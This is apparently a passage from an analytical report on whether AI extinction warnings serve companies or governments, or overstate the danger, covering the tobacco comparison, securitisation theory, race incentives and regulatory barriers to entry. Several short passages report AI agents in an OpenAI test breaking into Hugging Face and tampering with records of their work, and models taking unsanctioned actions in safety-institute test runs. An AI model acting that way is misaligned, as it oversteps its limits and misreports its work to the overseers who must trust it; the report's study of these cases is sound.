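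Journalists can strengthen this authority without meaning to. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that reporters assume the people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was not unreasonable, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." In the same essay, Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

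Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, finds the sequence of events in September 2026 convenient. Coxon frightened the public, Amodei proposed rules within days, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within a day. Kinzinger takes the danger seriously and thinks Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies might be a good idea. But he notes that a rule large companies can afford may keep smaller rivals out, and he believes competitors agree so quickly only when the deal suits them all.

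The speed of the agreement could also be explained by companies wanting to slow down but fearing they would lose to their rivals. A company in that position would quickly accept any rule that binds them all. The sequence of events Kinzinger describes fits this explanation as well as it fits his own.

Companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model behaves in tests. Governments have to consult these companies but can check what they say, as Britain tries to do through its AI Security Institute.

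### Protection from blame

A company that has asked for regulation can say after an accident that it warned everyone and that the government failed to act. The Atlantic compares this with the public relations of tobacco and oil companies. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an anti-surveillance group, thought AI companies were trying to avoid the scrutiny that Facebook and Twitter had attracted.

Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won’t Be Enough for AI Accountability*, noted that senators gave Altman a friendlier hearing that May than Congress had given Mark Zuckerberg in 2018. But Zuckerberg had also called for regulation, and his hearing was still tense. He appeared after scandals over privacy and misinformation, while Altman appeared six months after launching a popular product. These circumstances explain the friendlier reception at least as well as anything Altman said about regulation.

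Asking for regulation in general also commits a company to very little. Days after his testimony, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave. Bender concluded that sensible regulation was threatening the business model.

Companies can also shift blame onto their AI systems. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use them. Luccioni and LaCroix apply this argument to the break-in at Hugging Face. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of its software. But OpenAI was running the test, so the agents' behaviour doesn't excuse the company and is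 a reason to ask what precautions it took.

A public warning can even hurt a company in court. Negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a company whose chief executive predicted it will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Outsiders could look for the following signs that each mechanism is at work:

| Mechanism | What we should see if it works | What would count against it |
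|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Warnings increase before companies raise money, and investors respond by paying more | Investors withdraw after warnings, or people with nothing to sell warn just as often |
| Attention | News coverage, funding and laws on present harms shrink as attention to extinction grows | Both grow together |
| Authority | Company staff become advisers, and the final rules follow their proposals | Governments build their own expertise and overrule the companies |
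| Protection from blame | Companies that gave warnings face milder hearings and penalties after similar accidents | Courts treat the warnings as proof that a company foresaw the harm |

Some of these signs would be ambiguous. For example, company researchers might warn more often before a funding round because a new model had just frightened them, so the timing alone wouldn't reveal their motive.

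### The comparison with tobacco

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, published the most developed historical comparison in April 2026. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) begins with a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They discussed how to respond to scientific findings that might lead the government to curb smoking. They called for more research rather than fighting the findings directly, and this let them argue for decades that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation.

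Kayser-Bril says that other industries copied this strategy and that technology companies still use it for their older products. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that there was too little evidence to blame the companies' products for addiction. In his view, AI executives talk about possible catastrophes instead of asking for more evidence of present harm, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

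The comparison with tobacco works best as a point about who chooses the question under debate. Cigarette makers kept asking whether smoking really caused disease, and AI executives ask whether future systems will escape human control, which nobody can settle soon. In both cases, regulators could wait for an answer while the product stayed on sale. Both industries have also paid for much of the relevant research. Bender and Hanna complain that too many AI publications come from company laboratories or academic groups with heavy industry funding.

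The main weakness in the comparison is that warnings invite the kind of regulation that doubt discourages. The Center for AI Safety's political arm backed California's SB 1047, and Bernie Sanders cites the warnings in support of his ban. An executive who only wanted to avoid regulation would take a considerable risk by issuing such warnings. Also, outside scientists in the 1950s found the danger and the companies disputed it, whereas Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't run AI companies, share the executives' concern.

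Kayser-Bril's account of 2023 also needs correcting. He treats the pause letter as a move by executives to divert attention from the EU's AI Act. Musk did sign it and carried on building AI, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, companies with much to lose from the act, were not among its prominent signatories. The letter also included a call for more regulation. Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it.

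His evidence about governments is more useful. He points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 do not include societal collapse among AI's risks, while Ursula von der Leyen spoke of extinction in September 2023. Officials had clearly adopted a new concern, but they had not necessarily abandoned the older ones. The AI Act, for example, still covers discrimination.

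Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. AI companies might behave differently because danger and commercial value are more closely linked in AI. A model that can find dangerous software flaws is worth more to a security team for that reason, whereas the risk of a meltdown doesn't make a reactor any better at producing electricity. The argument that warnings serve as promotion is therefore more plausible for AI than it would be for nuclear power.

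### Useful beliefs without lies

Two different accusations often appear together. One is that executives pretend to believe in the danger to make money. The other is that they sincerely believe in it, but the belief spreads partly because it is useful to people with money.

A fair amount of evidence counts against the first accusation, at least as a general explanation. Altman wrote about the danger before he helped to found OpenAI, and Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic. Bender asks why those who stay are still building AI if they think it is so dangerous. Smith suggests that they may hope it will make them immortal, or expect someone else to build it anyway. The second is Anthropic's stated reason, and someone can keep building AI for that reason without lying about the risk.

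The second accusation could be true even if nobody conspired. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers believe AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous. AI companies hire 30 per cent of these believers, who are keen to work on it, but only 5 per cent of the other 900. The companies then employ 30 believers and 45 others, so believers make up 40 per cent of their researchers but only 10 per cent of the profession. Investors can have a similar effect by funding the founders with the grandest expectations, as can journalists by quoting the researchers who make the most dramatic claims.

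Bristow and colleagues conclude that well-meaning academics and campaigners can unintentionally promote corporate interests, and note that media companies also profit from dramatic stories. Ball thinks that the industry spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius and now seems to believe it. Even Kayser-Bril, who accuses the companies of duplicity, doubts that their leaders agreed on a strategy at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

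Luccioni and LaCroix extend the argument to the companies' opponents, suggesting that protesters who attack "AI" as a single, independent force may reinforce the image that helps companies sell it. But they also say that the industry's elites actively cultivate and weaponise alarm, which is a claim about intention and needs separate evidence.

A belief can be useful to a company and still be true. Fear of fire helps companies sell smoke alarms, but fire is a real danger. Insiders may also believe in the danger of AI because they have seen more than outsiders, rather than because companies hired people who already believed in it. Researchers could test this by comparing what people thought before they joined an AI company with what they thought a few years later. Selection affects critics too, since magazines that want an attack on the industry will ask people who already dislike it.

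This version of the argument is therefore easier to defend than an accusation of lying, though it proves less. It gives governments a reason to seek advice from people with no stake in AI companies, but no reason to assume that the companies' warnings are wrong.

### What the critics would do instead

Most of the critics want governments to start with existing laws. The experts The Atlantic interviewed suggest enforcing civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property law, using antitrust law against dominant companies, and requiring developers to document their training data. Cahn would presume that an AI system is prejudiced until its maker proves otherwise, so a person who lost a job or a flat would no longer have to prove that it was.

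Luccioni and LaCroix point to cases where ordinary law has already worked, though they acknowledge that these are still isolated. Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to the largest known copyright settlement. Luccioni and LaCroix also favour stronger protection for workers and narrow new laws, such as Colorado's rules against discrimination by hiring software.

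The critics care about labour and privacy because AI depends on people's work and data. Bender and Hanna describe poorly paid contractors who label traumatic material so that chatbots can filter it out. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* rejects self-regulation and calls for public rules based on the rights of people whom AI harms now. Meehan's article in Tech Policy Press proposes a funded agency that would send in independent auditors and could fine companies and their leaders.

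Not all critics wanted a new agency. Whittaker dismissed Altman's proposal for one as "warmed-up leftovers", and Raji expected it to take decades. Britain founded its testing institute within six months, but the institute can't force companies to submit models, so Raji may still be right about how long a regulator with real powers would take.

Many of these measures would also help if the extinction warnings are correct. Independent audits could reveal dangerous capabilities as well as bias, and liability gives companies a reason to prevent both kinds of harm. But because lawsuits come after the harm, they can compensate a tenant whom an algorithm wrongly rejected but can't help if, as Bengio fears, humanity has only one chance to get this right.

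A more radical remedy is public ownership. An essay in The Nation argues that the pursuit of profit and hostility to democracy are so fundamental to Silicon Valley that governments can't simply regulate them away, and that the public has almost no say in what the industry builds or who pays for it. Public ownership, which the essay does not propose, would address that complaint more directly than regulation. A publicly owned laboratory would not need to impress shareholders. But it could still lose control of a system, and the government that owned it would have its own reasons to describe AI as a matter of survival.

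## The case that the warnings serve states

Governments, like AI companies, can gain from talk of extinction, because people who believe their survival is at stake may accept secrecy, surveillance and military spending that they would otherwise oppose. Critics who make this argument often draw on the theory of *securitisation* from international relations. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to survival, so that exceptional state measures seem justified.

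Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Its four main elements are a speaker, a threat to the survival of something people value, an audience that accepts the claim, and measures that break the normal rules. Suppose a president says after a bombing that the nation will survive only if the police can detain suspects without trial. If the legislature agrees, it starts to treat terrorism as a matter of security instead of ordinary crime. The theory explains how such claims work but doesn't assess whether they are true. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that success means only that the claim was persuasive.

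### How well the theory fits AI

In the theory, the speaker usually has power over the response. Scientists and company heads were the first to warn about AI, and most of them can't order a government to act. Politicians such as Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning later. A critic who says the warning serves states therefore has to show how officials used it.

The threat is also unusual because governments might want superintelligence for themselves. A politician can say that AI could escape everyone's control, or that a rival country could get superintelligence first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the first kind of claim *macrosecuritisation* because it presents all of humanity as in danger. The second kind presents one nation as in danger from an enemy.

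The audience has accepted only part of the claim. Many Americans tell pollsters they worry about extinction, but Congress has passed no law on superintelligence.

The theory fits worst on exceptional measures. Most governments responded to the warnings with summits, voluntary promises and ordinary laws about testing and disclosure. Bernie Sanders's "national emergency" is close to a textbook case because it combines a threat to survival with a demand for a ban, but he is a senator in opposition and his colleagues have not yet accepted it. The US government did something more exceptional when it temporarily halted two Anthropic models without published criteria, but the administration responsible generally dismisses talk of extinction.

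A looser version of the theory would cover more of these cases. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, shows that the 1998 book is inconsistent about whether anyone must actually break the rules. She proposes that securitisation succeeds when someone identifies a threat, changes policy, and cites the threat to justify the change. By that standard, Andy Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI would count. But if creating a committee is enough, calling something a successful securitisation no longer implies that a government has done anything alarming.

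### Racing a rival

The best-known version of the argument about states appeared in a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. It said that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to develop and control it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

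If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, coming second in the race would threaten a country's survival, and any precaution that slows a country down would look dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that belief in this kind of dominance could set off an intense security dilemma. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes a security dilemma as a situation in which one state acts to protect itself, others can't tell whether it is preparing to attack, and the precautions they take in response leave everyone less safe.

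Companies and politicians have used the AI race as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites what AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Google, for example, described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". The article argues that such language turns choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival.

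However, these examples are about losing to China, not losing control of AI. The race argument depends on people believing that AI is powerful, which they can believe without fearing extinction. Nature's editorial therefore blames the warnings for a rivalry that also has other sources.

Private conversations offer better evidence that officials cared more about the race with China than they admitted. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who spoke off the record with senior officials in the Biden administration. The officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the journalists concluded that every move was meant to keep China from winning. This summary is second-hand, but it concerns the same administration that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

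The same work quotes a claim that the US-China race began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race is among companies, most of them American. Scholars reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general technology rather than a weapon. They accept that military uses of AI could produce an arms race.

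### Chips, secrecy and a state-led project

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. Exporters need a licence for chips above set levels of performance. The government cited concerns about China's military, weapons and surveillance. The 2022 controls came before ChatGPT and more than seven months before the extinction statement, so the 2023 warnings can't have caused them.

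The warnings could still help governments defend or extend such controls. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a later US order restricted investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", partly because AI products could improve those countries' cyber capabilities. But export and investment controls slow only rival countries. A government that feared superintelligence no matter who built it would also have to slow its own companies.

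In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to connect the fear of losing control of AI with the fear of falling behind China. He thought AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that superintelligence would soon follow and bring a decisive military advantage. He wanted AI laboratories to guard their secrets far better against China, and expected the US government to take charge of AI development within a few years. He argued that a large lead over China would give the United States time to slow down and make its systems safe.

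Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the US lead survives the race and the government then uses it for safety. The lead will shrink if China responds by speeding up, and if China doesn't, the government will be under pressure to use its advantage while it lasts. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China went further and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI as capable as people.

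*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, rejects such a project. They argue that a rival would see it as a bid for domination and try to sabotage it, and that the threat of sabotage could deter every country from attempting one. They also want governments to track advanced chips and protect model parameters from theft. The paper therefore supports secrecy, control of computing and military preparation, but not a race to superintelligence.

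Chip tracking could also increase surveillance. Inspecting a data centre with 100,000 chips affects only a handful of companies. But if better software halved the computation needed for a dangerous model each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after little more than three years, and to 10²⁴ after nearly seven. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor universities and small firms as well. Existing thresholds are far too high to affect them, but a permanent limit on AI might need monitoring that becomes more intrusive every year.

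### Military use

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, say that talk of an arms race and extinction has let AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable in military systems. Older safety engineering assigned that decision differently. Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on nuclear power, thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

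The AI warnings' 10 per cent chance that everyone dies within ten years amounts to about 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, or 100 times Starr's limit. An official who believed that estimate and used nuclear standards would stop the technology rather than rush it into the armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West are right to criticise anyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons but rejects nuclear safety rules. But they treat fear of extinction and rivalry with China as joint causes of military adoption, when only the rivalry gives generals a reason to hurry.

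### Looking active

A leader can also use a distant danger to appear serious without upsetting anyone today. Kayser-Bril notes that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds after quoting the extinction warning in 2023, and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence is awkward for her, but it doesn't show that the warning made the Act easier to weaken. European companies had openly lobbied for lighter rules so that they could compete.

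Luccioni and LaCroix compare alarm about AI with earlier panics such as the red scare, when American politicians used fear of communists to justify repression. They cite research suggesting that political and media elites direct public frustration at visible targets in unstable times. But the red scare's victims had little power to fight back, whereas a politician who attacks AI takes on some of the world's richest companies.

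### The call to nationalise

Distrust of companies can lead to demands for more state power. In October 2026 the US news outlet Zeteo published a column calling for AI companies to be nationalised. The column attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, saying it would permit a model to kill up to 50 people before regulators could block its release. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. The column's better point is that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they have to guess whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

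Nationalisation would give officials that view and remove shareholder pressure. If the real race is between American companies, a single public owner could end it.

The public might see even less, however. A government would probably classify much of the work, as it does with other technology of military value. Jacob Coxon could publish his warning on X after leaving Anthropic, but an employee of a secret state laboratory might go to prison for doing the same. China would also struggle to tell a safety programme from a military one. People who distrust companies could therefore get something close to the project Aschenbrenner expected, unless the law also guaranteed civilian control, published audits and protection for whistleblowers.

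### What official documents show

Several studies have looked for these patterns in what governments and their advisers say. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 US texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and the media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", and counted how often the codes appeared together.

| Code | With "regulation" | With "control" | With "militarisation" |
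|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 66 | 106 | 27 |
| Catastrophic | 19 | 41 | 0 |
| Threat | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Adversary | 1 | 13 | 18 |

Passages about catastrophe never overlapped with militarisation, but passages about an adversary often did. At least in these texts, this counts against the claim that fear of catastrophe itself feeds an arms race. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose government reports that already discussed security or risk, so the counts can't show how common such language is. The article was submitted in November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

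In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They scored words by how often they appear within 15 words of "safety", where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together. The highest-scoring word was "health" in the EU (0.52), "robustness" in the United States (0.38), and "stability" in China (0.24), where one word means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments use the same vocabulary for things as different as certifying a product, making a system reliable, and keeping social order.

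The evidence for the European result is much stronger than for the other two. "Robustness" appears in only 15 of the overlapping stretches of US text, and a single use of the word would account for all 15 if the researchers moved their 15-word window one word at a time. By the same calculation, the Chinese result rests on about nine uses of "stability" and the European one on at least 65 uses of "health". None of the three lists of closest words includes "extinction" or "survival", which suggests that the language of the 2023 warnings had little influence on how these texts describe safety.

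In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most participants represented the technology industry, and some participants presented alternative approaches to regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. This shows that appeals to patriotism were useful in the debate, without establishing that they changed any senator's vote.

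In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three AI manifestos with policies in several countries. They found that Trump's 2025 order treats AI as a contest for global leadership, that Russia treats it as a strategic asset, and that China ties it to national development rather than to existential risk. They admit they can't explain how ideas from the manifestos reach policymakers.

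### Warnings as a reason for restraint

These findings support the main reply to the critics, that governments with the strongest interest in racing have often played down the danger. The Trump administration is the clearest example. The administration would have good reason to spread fear of extinction if that fear were a useful excuse for racing.

Other people use the same fear to argue against an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives three reasons not to compete: loss of control, the risk of war, and the automation of nuclear decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear treaties as its model because they also dealt with dangers to human existence. American and Chinese officials have agreed to hold talks on AI.

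A simple example shows why a warning can support both racing and restraint. Suppose that a country gains 10 points if it wins the race and loses 10 if it comes second, and that both countries lose 100 if either loses control of AI. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but haste makes loss of control one and a half times as likely as when only one races. The table gives one country's expected score when a lone racer has a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of losing control.

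| Choice | 1 per cent, rival holds back | 1 per cent, rival races | 10 per cent, rival holds back | 10 per cent, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10.9 | 0 | −19 |
| Race | 8.9 | −1.5 | −1 | −15 |

If the danger is 1 per cent, each country does better to race whatever its rival does. At 10 per cent, each does best to copy the other, so both would hold back if each could check that the other was doing so. A credible warning therefore makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. The example also shows why a government determined to race would prefer people to think the danger is small.

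Price and Connelly's objection in *Nature and the machines* fits this reasoning. They complain that *Nature* ignored the consequences of being wrong. If the danger is real and influential people stop discussing it, governments lose their best reason to hold back.

### Whether the theory can be tested

A critic can say that some governments raise the alarm to justify racing to build AI, and that others deny the danger to avoid slowing down. These explanations cover anything a government might say, so no statement could count against the theory that the warnings serve states. Stritzel (2007) had already complained that securitisation theory was often too vague.

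The theory also doesn't explain sudden changes well. The United States was in the same position relative to China the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 as the day before, but its government soon talked about AI very differently. The national interest can't explain that change, although the interests and beliefs of particular leaders might.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. Countries that are behind in AI should welcome a pause, so the theory might predict that they would warn of the risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined 35 public statements by African governments and the African Union, and found a group that presents AI mainly as a source of growth and pays little attention to risk. But a defender of the theory could reply that these governments want investment, so their statements also serve their interests.

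A better test would predict what governments will do and then compare the prediction with their actions. If warnings serve state power, governments that cite them should choose measures that restrict rivals or increase their own discretion, and avoid measures that bind themselves. Biden's order counts slightly against the theory, because it made American developers report their largest training runs. The theory would be much weaker if the United States or China cited the danger of losing control of AI, limited its own most capable systems, including military ones, and let foreign inspectors verify the limits. It would be weaker still if that country kept to the limits while it was ahead.

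The absence of such a limit doesn't prove the theory, because a government that sincerely feared superintelligence might also refuse to stop if it couldn't check that its rival had stopped too. Internal records could help distinguish the two explanations. The warning was probably a pretext if officials who warned the public about losing control talked only about China in private, but probably not if they were just as worried about losing control in private.

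## The case that the danger is overstated and regulation would do more harm

A sincere warning can be mistaken, and governments can do harm by acting on it. People who take this view make three claims that depend on different evidence. The technical claim is that AI systems are not on course to escape human control. The economic claim is that rules written out of fear protect large companies from small ones. The national claim is that a country that slows down gives up its lead over China and some of AI's benefits.

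Few people defend all three. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, said in 2025 that superintelligence beyond human control was among the "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). But he complained that Anthropic exaggerated the danger far beyond the evidence.

| Who | On the danger | On new rules | On China |
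|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | AI takeover is science fiction | Opposes a slowdown | Not part of his argument here |
| David Sacks | A legitimate worry, but exaggerated | They would favour Anthropic over start-ups | China would win |
| Jensen Huang | No chance that the world ends by 2030 | Existing law comes first | Rules would weaken US companies |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Companies have good reason to prevent harm | Each company can act alone | Not part of his argument here |
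| Donald Trump | Dismisses it | Existing law is enough | The United States must keep its lead |

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* covers his argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. People compete for status and territory because evolution favoured ancestors who did, but engineers don't need to build those urges into a machine. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without seeking power.

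The people who give the warnings mostly rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. That idea doesn't assume an urge to dominate, so LeCun's argument is a good answer to films about vengeful robots but not to these warnings. To answer them, he has to show that developers can make a system respect limits even when breaking them would help it reach its goal.

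According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can adjust language models to avoid dangerous answers, and that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets. Aviation shows that engineers can make a dangerous technology very safe. However, they did it partly through compulsory certification, and Sacks opposes compulsory approval for AI. They also learned from crashes, which works only if people survive the worst failures.

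LeCun is equally unworried by the July break-in at Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test models. He is right that better security would have stopped the agents. But OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face or tamper with the records of their work. They pursued their goal by means nobody had approved, which is the problem Stuart Russell illustrates with King Midas.

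The incident was not unique. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Such results show that today's models do not reliably stay within their instructions, but not that the models persistently pursue power.

LeCun also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, the accidents are preventable, but the companies may need outside help to prevent them.

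### Whether language models can reach human-level intelligence

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun told an audience in Paris that they are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports in French. He wants AI to learn how the physical world works and predict what will happen next. A small child knows, without having read about it, that a cup pushed off a table will fall. LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of only predicting words.

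If he is right, superintelligence requires an invention that nobody has made yet. Strict limits on language models would then burden useful products without reducing the danger, and might not cover that invention once it is made.

The warnings don't depend on language models, though. If LeCun's company succeeds, people could lose control of a system built his way instead. OpenAI's chief scientist argues that a system may become dangerous without resembling a person if it surpasses people at enough of the abilities that matter.

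In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. This exception matters because AI research depends heavily on both, so a model that cannot navigate a kitchen could still help build a better model.

There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Freedom Bunker reports that in November METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. We also can't tell from one doubling whether the acceleration will continue.

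Results in mathematics and coding weaken the idea that language models are too limited to be dangerous, as does the 32-step attack that one model completed on a simulated company network. The mathematics and coding results do not refute LeCun's claim about understanding the physical world.

LeCun adds that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over. Gradual progress would give people time to correct mistakes, but it might still be too fast for governments. The EU proposed the AI Act more than four years before its duties began to apply to the most capable models.

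### How a rule becomes a barrier to entry

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI regulation could create a *barrier to entry*, a cost that established firms can bear but newcomers cannot. He drew on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are company heads who would gain from restricted competition.

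Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its sales, to spend $20 million a year on risk assessments, outside audits and specialist lawyers. Before the law, two firms each keep 20 per cent of their revenue as profit.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Profit before the law | $10 million | $4 billion |
| Cost of compliance | $20 million | $20 million |
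| Cost as a share of revenue | 40 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Result after the law | $10 million loss | $3.98 billion profit |

The large firm can recover the cost of the law by raising its prices by 0.1 per cent. The small firm would have to raise its prices by 40 per cent and keep all its customers, so investors are likely to stop funding it. With fewer rivals, the large firm may then be able to charge more and profit from the law overall. A price rise of 5 per cent would bring in $1 billion if its customers stayed, 50 times what the law costs it.

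Critics objected that regulation would favour established companies when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for US legislation on 30 November. He wants compulsory risk assessments and testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. One limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, replied that such rules let established companies write the law and shut out newcomers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* had made a similar complaint about his September essay, arguing that only wealthy companies could comply.

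Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Several existing laws have size exemptions too. The small firm in the table would therefore pay nothing. But a company whose revenue had just passed $500 million would spend 4 per cent of that revenue on compliance, 40 times the large firm's share. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute Amodei's account of how his preferred laws treat them.

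Compliance is also cheap compared with building a frontier model. Spending $20 million on it would add 2 per cent to a $1 billion annual research budget. The cost of computing power keeps out far more newcomers than the cost of an audit would.

Waiting for permission could be a more serious barrier. Sacks compares the proposed regulator to the DMV, the US driver licensing offices notorious for their queues. A start-up with six months of cash can't wait nine months for approval, whereas a large company can keep selling its older models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, subject to a defined administrative process. Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials with power over it. This concern seems reasonable,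 since the US government temporarily halted two Anthropic models in June without published criteria.

A law could also ban open-weight models without mentioning them, by requiring developers to monitor users and cut off those who misuse the model. Only a company that runs its own model can promise a regulator to do this. Anthropic says it has not called for a blanket ban on open-weight models and wants the same compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Even with the same tests, the remedies might affect open models differently, because a developer can't withdraw a model it has published after discovering a fault.

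Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He accepts that chains find the rules easier to follow, but thinks the rules still leave the public better off. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, although opening a restaurant requires far less money than training a frontier model.

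### Relying on customers and courts

Zuckerberg thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote in September, as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that companies also face liability for harm, and that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to improve safety without asking its competitors to do the same. According to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he also supports independent evaluators but wants companies to use them voluntarily.

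Customers can punish a company whose agent deletes their files, but they have less reason to punish one whose agent attacks somebody else, such as Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's test. Courts can make companies pay for harm to outsiders, but usually years later. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Meta recently agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The prospect of such a payment may make companies careful, but compensation would be useless if people had permanently lost control of AI.

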